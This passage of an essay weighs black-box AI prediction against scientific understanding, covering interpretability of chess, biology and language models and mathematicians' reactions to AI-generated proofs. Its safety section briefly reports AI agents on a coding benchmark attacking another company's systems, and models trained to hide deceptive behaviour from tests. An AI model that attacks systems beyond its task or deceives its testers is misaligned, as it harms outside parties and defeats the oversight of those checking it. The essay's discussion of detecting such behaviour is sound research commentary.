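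But nobody can say exactly what the concept is. The method doesn't describe it in words, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the concept's puzzles have in common. The grandmasters learned from worked examples, which is evidence that people can follow some of what the models have found, but this hasn't produced a law. It also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn, because the team selected concepts that were easy to teach.

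Some evidence suggests that much of a chess model's skill is unfamiliar to people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different model, with 270 million parameters, that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent. Human concepts therefore describe the deeper layers poorly, though people might still be able to learn new concepts.

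### From 7 billion parameters to 11 measurements

In biology, researchers have extracted from a model a finding short enough to fit on a page. Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters from the company Prima Mente, learned from human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. It can help detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that circulate in blood. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the company's attempt to find out what the model was relying on.

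Individual activations are hard to interpret because each usually helps represent many concepts at once. Goodfire therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, so each is more likely to correspond to one recognisable thing. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance at detecting the disease, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to the chemical marks.

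Goodfire then tried to do without the big model. The team calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, and kept the 11 of these 2,478 candidates that were most consistently useful. They used the 11 to fit a logistic regression, the same readable kind of formula that Breiman had compared with his random forest, to data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. They then tested it on 25 people from a separate group.

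The formula's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy person, was 0.78. Guessing would score 0.5. A formula based only on the chemical marks scored 0.55, and one based only on which cells the DNA came from scored 0.54. A formula combining all three kinds of information scored 0.84. The combined formula was no better than guessing at detecting Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it detects more than a general sign of brain disease.

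With only 25 people in the test, these scores are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the score of 0.78 runs from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.95, close to perfect. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) makes this objection more general, arguing that interpretability is about interpreting "the *model*, not the *world*". That is true, but researchers can test what they find in a model on the world, as Goodfire did with its second group of patients after using interpretability to choose which of many possible signals to test first.

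Eleven measurements are much easier to grasp than 7 billion parameters, so here a short, useful pattern did exist but had not been extracted. Like Breiman's ranking of blood tests, though, it isn't understanding in Smith's sense. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) comes closer to something reusable. It extracts a compact algorithm for blood cell development from a model of single cells. The researchers believe this is the first competitive algorithm obtained from a large model in this way. Holland, Kumar and colleagues are automating the search. In *Glyph* (2026), they use sparse autoencoders to extract features from models of clinical data, match them to standard medical concepts and check whether they are useful for discovery.

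### How much of a language model people can explain

Language is Smith's best example of a Cloud Law, and language models have proved harder to read. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. One represented literal or figurative hesitation. Strengthening the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model bring up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 percent of them.

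Researchers have also traced some circuits, the steps by which one feature activates another. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activates a feature for Texas. That feature and the one for "capital" then lead to "Austin". Amodei expected there to be millions of circuits, and people had found only a small number of them.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the newest broad survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) conclude that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained and are hard to apply to the largest models. Preparing one kind of tool for tracing circuits can take thousands of hours of chip time, even for a model with 9 billion parameters. Methods that need less computation usually give only a coarse picture. Nobody can reliably quantify how much of a model's behaviour researchers have explained, because different methods use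 incompatible measures of success.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most successes in explaining models come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, like the question about Dallas. An AI agent may instead work through many steps, with small errors building up.

A careful explanation can still be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic whose rules mathematicians know exactly. In 2023 one team explained how the networks did it. In 2024 another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that covered them. If this can happen with a task people fully understand, explanations of how a model writes an essay deserve much more caution.

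The survey also gives some support to Smith's idea that these patterns can't be stated briefly. A network distributes computation across many components, and any summary that people can read leaves out some of that computation. Barez and colleagues say nobody knows how much is lost or how much the loss matters. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever explain everything a model does, but it doesn't rule out short explanations of particular behaviours.

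Just asking the models, as the reader in 2023 seemed to hope people could do, may not be enough. A language model will readily explain its answer, but training rewards explanations that sound right, and these may have little to do with how the model reached the answer. Barez and colleagues report that extra training can make models much better at disclosing hidden objectives. They still recommend treating such reports as hypotheses and testing them, for instance by disabling a feature cited in the report and checking whether the answer changes.

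### What this means for safety

Amodei argued that people should learn how AI systems work internally before they become very powerful. Developers mostly check a model by watching how it behaves, which is a poor way to catch one that deceives its testers. Amodei compared this to asking people whether they are terrorists. He thought it "basically unacceptable" to know nothing about how such powerful systems work. He expected them as soon as 2026 or 2027, but thought a reliable "MRI for AI" would probably take five to ten years. He wanted companies to put more resources into interpretability, the study of how models work internally. He also wanted the United States to restrict chip exports to China so that American companies could slow down if necessary. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

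In 2023, Smith advised giving up on full interpretability and accepting black-box prediction as a different tool from science. His position and Amodei's conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei didn't need full interpretability. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the brain produces thoughts, and a developer might likewise detect deception in a model that is otherwise mostly unexplained. Smith's worry in 2025 about unreliable technology also brought him closer to Amodei.

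There is some evidence that partial methods work. Barez and colleagues cite models that researchers had trained to hide deceptive behaviour from standard tests, but other researchers could still detect it from the models' activations. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others had to find it. More than one succeeded, some with interpretability tools. People had planted the flaw in both cases, so it is less clear that these methods would find one that arose by accident.

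Black boxes are riskier as agents that act on their own than as tools whose output people can check first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents assigned to solve a coding benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Investigators found that one agent had described the attack in its written reasoning as "outside intended scope". They could discover this without looking inside the model, but they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable themselves. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress tests at Anthropic, wrote that checking models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones.

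Smith was probably right that nobody will make AI fully interpretable, but that is a poor reason to give up on interpreting parts of it. A more serious doubt is whether interpretability makes AI systems safer in practice, which Barez and colleagues call largely untested. They want developers to use it alongside other safeguards, because many interpretability tools examine a simplified copy of the model. The original may be deceptive even if researchers find no sign of deception in the copy.

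## What is left of scientific understanding

Smith is willing to accept models that nobody fully understands because he thinks the main purpose of knowledge is control. Many scientists think the purpose is understanding, so they would consider their main task unfinished if a model made perfect predictions that nobody could explain.

### The perfect native speaker

The linguist Norbert Hornstein made this case directly against Smith in *Explanation, prediction and control* (2017), a post on the blog Faculty of Language. He was answering both Smith's 2017 post on deep learning and "Alien Knowledge", a *Wired* article that proposed that science could advance without models, theories or mechanisms if it had enough data.

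Hornstein granted that people took aspirin for headaches before anyone knew how it worked, and that a reliable correlation is all they need for many practical purposes. He even allowed that tracking correlations might sometimes give better control than a model built on basic principles. But he rejected the *Wired* article's further claim that correlation on a large enough scale is a new kind of understanding.

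Hornstein used language as his test case. Most English speakers accept "Who do you think left?" and reject "Who do you think that left?", though few could say why. He imagined a program that rates every sentence exactly as a typical native speaker would, but whose workings nobody can interpret. He thought it would have no scientific value, because we already have such programs and "they are called native speakers". Real speakers can also paraphrase, rhyme and say what a sentence means. Linguists want to know how people do all this, and a program that nobody can interpret wouldn't help them find out.

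This rests on a view of science in which researchers make progress by ignoring most of the data. Gravity works the same way on bodies of every shape, but its strength is much easier to measure with two perfect spheres than with two irregular lumps, and the result also holds for the lumps. On this view, building a model to fit everything people say is the wrong approach. The Google researchers whom Smith admires gave the opposite advice, to "follow the data".

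"No value" is too strong, though. Researchers can run experiments on a network that they can't run on a child. They could remove every sentence of a certain type from its training text, much as Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones, and then test whether it judged such sentences correctly. If it did, that would show that a learner can pick up this piece of grammar from the rest of the language, even if nobody understood how the network worked. It wouldn't show that children learn it that way, but it would bear on an old dispute in Hornstein's field over how much of grammar is inborn.

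The argument also works best for the study of minds, where scientists can already watch the thing they want to explain perform the task. By contrast, nobody already had accurate cyclone tracks five days ahead. Hornstein aimed his argument at cognitive science and neuroscience, and expected physics to be fine. He was encouraged by Doris Tsao, who studies brain cells that respond to faces. Tsao thought that uninterpretable neural networks had made neuroscientists pessimistic about ever interpreting the brain, and offered her own recordings from the visual system as a counterexample.

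Smith has a good reply to most of this, since he doesn't call black-box prediction "understanding". In his 2023 Noahpinion essay he reserved that word for simple, general principles and conceded that AI is unscientific "in a formal sense". He was less careful in 2017, when he described deep learning in one sentence as a possible new way to "understand and control" the world and in the next as a way to stop needing to understand it. With the meaning of the word settled, he and Hornstein largely agree about what black boxes do, but they disagree about how much it matters that black boxes explain nothing.

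Hornstein's second worry, which still applies, was about money. The public mostly values science for its cures and gadgets, and American funding agencies ask applicants to describe the wider impact of their work. If black boxes can supply the cures and gadgets, he feared, theoretical science will have no more prestige than English and history departments. This follows from Smith's ranking, because a government that wants control and can get it from a model has less reason to pay for an explanation.

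The mathematician Henry Cohn thinks such a government would be making a mistake. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that "understanding and utility are inseparable". In his view, people can't just ask mathematicians for an answer and skip the reasons, because they need understanding to work out what to ask. This challenges Smith's argument on its own terms, since it implies that control requires understanding.

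Cohn is partly right. The mayor who builds roads in stagnant blocks because roads and growth go together has asked the wrong question, and a more accurate answer won't help. But "inseparable" is too strong. People in the path of a hurricane know what they want to find out, and biologists had wanted to predict protein shapes for decades before AlphaFold. People built the most successful black boxes to answer questions they had already settled on. Cohn's point is much stronger for research in which nobody yet knows the right question.

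### Chess, marathons and an alien

In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), the complexity scientists Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer consider what happens if machines can do all the useful parts of science. Without mentioning Smith, they reject the idea that usefulness gives science its meaning. They write that usefulness is a good reason to fund science but "shaky ground" for a philosophy of it.

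Kempes and Krakauer's main comparison is chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and twenty years later AlphaZero reached a superhuman level after nine hours of training. Yet more people play chess now than ever, and grandmasters use the programs as coaches. Likewise, a Bugatti Chiron could cover a marathon's distance in about 12 minutes, ten times faster than the record holder Sebastian Sawe, and nobody thinks this makes running pointless. They also point to mechanical watches, which survived the arrival of far more accurate quartz watches in 1969.

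These examples show that people will go on doing science for its own sake, but they give less assurance that many will be able to. Spectators watch a marathon to see what a human body can do, but a patient with cancer doesn't care whether a human found the drug. The Swiss watch industry was devastated before it recovered by selling intricate watches whose extra machinery often serves only to show off the maker's skill. Science could survive in a similar way but as a much smaller profession, which is what Hornstein feared.

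Some researchers already talk this way. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, wrote in September 2026 that if he ever proved another theorem, he expected it to be for "enjoyment or edification" and not because anyone needed him to.

Kempes and Krakauer make a better comparison, to an alien that lands on Earth already knowing everything scientists hope to discover. People would first have to learn to communicate with it. Then they would have to learn what it knows, perhaps over generations, and argue about where its knowledge doesn't match theirs. This would be real research with practical uses, whereas the marathon offers only a challenge. But Kempes and Krakauer assume that people can learn from the alien, while Smith, who compares people to a dog faced with quantum mechanics, assumes that often they won't be able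 to.

### Solutions without insight

Mathematicians have faced this sooner than most. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes OpenAI's announcement on 8 September 2026 that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the affair, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

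Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a protest titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Terence Tao and the other signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. They write that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding.

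Their argument depends on how mathematics used to work. Nobody could solve a famous problem without new ideas, so a solution showed that somebody had found some. Other mathematicians then spent years giving talks about those ideas and simplifying them, until a student could learn them from a textbook. A few eventually became tools that everyone uses. The medallists fear that AI companies are now producing solutions without the rest of this process. They complain that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. They also point out that supervisors often give students problems to develop their skills, and that already having the answer defeats this purpose.

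A marathon time works in a similar way. Two hours is excellent evidence of fitness, provided the person didn't drive.

The declaration is the clearest statement of the opposite ranking, though it isn't about Smith. By 18 September it had over 7,000 signatures. The medallists also treat understanding as useful. They note that modern technology rests on mathematical tools, and they describe ideas spreading until the whole population uses some of them. A defender of Smith could say that this makes understanding a slow route to control. The medallists would presumably answer that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will be useful.

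Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that standards for understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb. It may likewise take "a village" to interpret what an AI system produces.

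This is a fair point about size, but whoever wrote each part of the classification understood that part, so the village could build on that understanding. An AI system can produce a proof before anyone understands any part of it.

In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, suggests as a practical remedy that universities give novel "motivated explanations" the kind of credit they have given new proofs. This seems sensible if proofs are becoming easier to produce and explanations aren't, although a committee can judge whether a proof is correct much more easily than whether an explanation is illuminating.

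### Results that people can read

All of this makes the AI of 2026 an awkward fit for Smith's essay. He described predictions with no readable reasons behind them. A proof consists of reasons. Take the sums of the first few odd numbers:

1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16

The totals are all square numbers. A neural network could pick up the pattern from examples and predict the next total, but nobody could be sure that it would still be right for the first billion odd numbers. A proof settles the matter:

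k² + (2k + 1) = (k + 1)²

If the first k odd numbers add up to k², then adding the next one, 2k + 1, gives (k + 1)². The pattern holds for k = 1, so it holds for 2, for 3 and for every number after that.

It makes no difference whether a person or a black-box machine found this argument, because readers can check each line instead of trusting the source. The proof therefore avoids the main weakness Smith saw in black-box prediction, which is that it fails at unpredictable times. Mathematicians can also use a program called Lean to check the proof, if someone has written it in Lean's formal language. They then only need to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

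Checking a result is still different from understanding it. In the 1970s mathematicians proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to a very large number of cases and had a computer check them. People can follow why that settles the question, but the cases don't give much insight.

| Result | Reasons available? | Who has followed them? |
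|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's shape for a protein | No, only a test in the laboratory | Nobody |
| The four-colour theorem | Yes, but largely a long list of cases | Experts, apart from the computer's case-by-case work |
| The AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Yes | Experts |
| Most of OpenAI's October manuscripts | Yes | Few people or none so far |

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture rules out a quantum computer needing exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary one to answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. The Quantum Insider reported in November 2026, in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, that a startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had found a proof on the third day of a run. Lean has checked the proof. Experts have also worked through it and understood it, as Aaronson wrote that month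 in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* Two months earlier, he had doubted that anyone would need another theorem from him, but people were still needed to understand this one.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and a day later it withdrew three of them over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). The Xena Project reported in November that about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code that a computer can check, which leaves roughly 400 without it. If a group of experts needed a month to digest each manuscript, one group would take 60 years to finish all 722, and 60 groups would take a year, by which time there would be many more manuscripts.

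The physicist Rikab Gambhir mocked the release as a list of "highly obscure barely-readable facts that *might* be true". In *Why are we even doing all this?*, Gambhir (2026) describes them as facts nobody can understand. This is good satire, but it treats two problems as one. When a result has no explanation, as with a protein shape from AlphaFold, someone still has to discover it. If the explanation exists but few people have read it, money and time can provide more readers.

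OpenAI seems to have accepted much of what the medallists had said about answers and understanding. For a later release in October, it described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", according to Reece (2026), in *AI-assisted science*. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to make sense of the results, though this doesn't provide enough experts to do the work.

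Whether readers will be enough depends on whether AI's ideas are beyond people or only take them longer to learn. Smith compares people to a dog, which could study forever and never learn quantum mechanics. The computer scientist Amit Sahai compares them to fellow students who gave up on mathematics because the best students learned so much faster, though they could understand the same ideas with more time. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) writes that every mathematician will now feel "unable to keep up", because AI systems are producing "beautiful new ideas" and not just quick calculations. The evidence from mathematics so far supports Sahai's comparison, since experts understood the Aaronson–Ambainis proof within weeks. Harder proofs may change that, and people probably don't choose the least readable proofs to study first.

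### Smith's tireless researcher

Smith's writing has moved in the same direction. *Superintelligence is already here, today*, which he published on Noahpinion earlier in 2026, describes AI as roughly human reasoning combined with a computer's speed and memory, able to read a whole scientific literature in minutes without getting bored. Its examples include about 100 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that AI had helped to mark as solved, mostly by finding solutions already in the literature, and an automated laboratory in which GPT-5 proposed experiments, learned from the results and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent. Human researchers do the same kinds of work, but more slowly and in smaller amounts.

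Smith relied a good deal on Tao, who then saw a convenient division of labour. People would keep working on hard problems for months, while AI went through a thousand obscure ones and picked out the easiest. By September AI was also solving the famous problems, and Tao had signed the medallists' declaration. Tao still wants to use AI, and in *Math 2.0* (2026) he hopes for tools that sustain the mathematical community and keep understanding involved when people apply mathematics to the world.

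Smith became more optimistic over the same months. In *A golden age of science is coming*, published on 29 October, Smith (2026) writes that the number of "effective researchers" no longer has a limit, because anyone with enough chips can run more of them. A human scientist needs decades of training to reach the frontier of a field, while AI gets there very quickly and can also show human scientists where it is.

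This argument differs from the one Smith made in 2023, although both begin with an obstacle to scientific progress. In 2023 the obstacle was complexity. Many of the remaining subjects might have no simple laws, in which case a million more researchers looking for them wouldn't get far. In October 2026 it was a shortage of trained minds, made worse by low birth rates and by the years it takes to learn what others already know. If that is the obstacle, AI can help by doing more ordinary science, without any need for a third magic.

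Both could be true of different fields, and Smith hasn't dropped the older idea. His "Cloud Laws", useful patterns too complex for people to grasp, also date from 2026. He wondered at the end of the superintelligence essay whether people would one day question AI "like an oracle" and get answers that are usually right but hard to verify. He expected this in fields with no physical experiments and eventually no human involvement. Mathematics also lacks physical experiments, but its answers can come with proofs, so the description fits social science better.

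When Smith reposted the original essay on Noahpinion in 2025, he worried that AI would leave humanity "infantilized". He argued that the industrial age had been an age of reason because anyone who wondered how a machine worked could take it apart and look. People who live among machines that nobody can inspect might lose the habit of expecting explanations.

Smith makes the industrial age sound more transparent than it was. Most people who owned a radio couldn't have explained how it worked, but they could assume that some engineer could. Nobody can yet say the same about a large language model or about how AlphaFold gets from a protein's sequence to its shape, so Smith's fear still makes sense for those systems.

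The danger with proofs is different, because the explanation is on the page but people may stop reading it. The medallists' concern about students is similar, since people learn to think of new problems by spending years working on existing ones. Better interpretability wouldn't help with that. Universities would have to keep training and paying people to understand results that a machine has already obtained.
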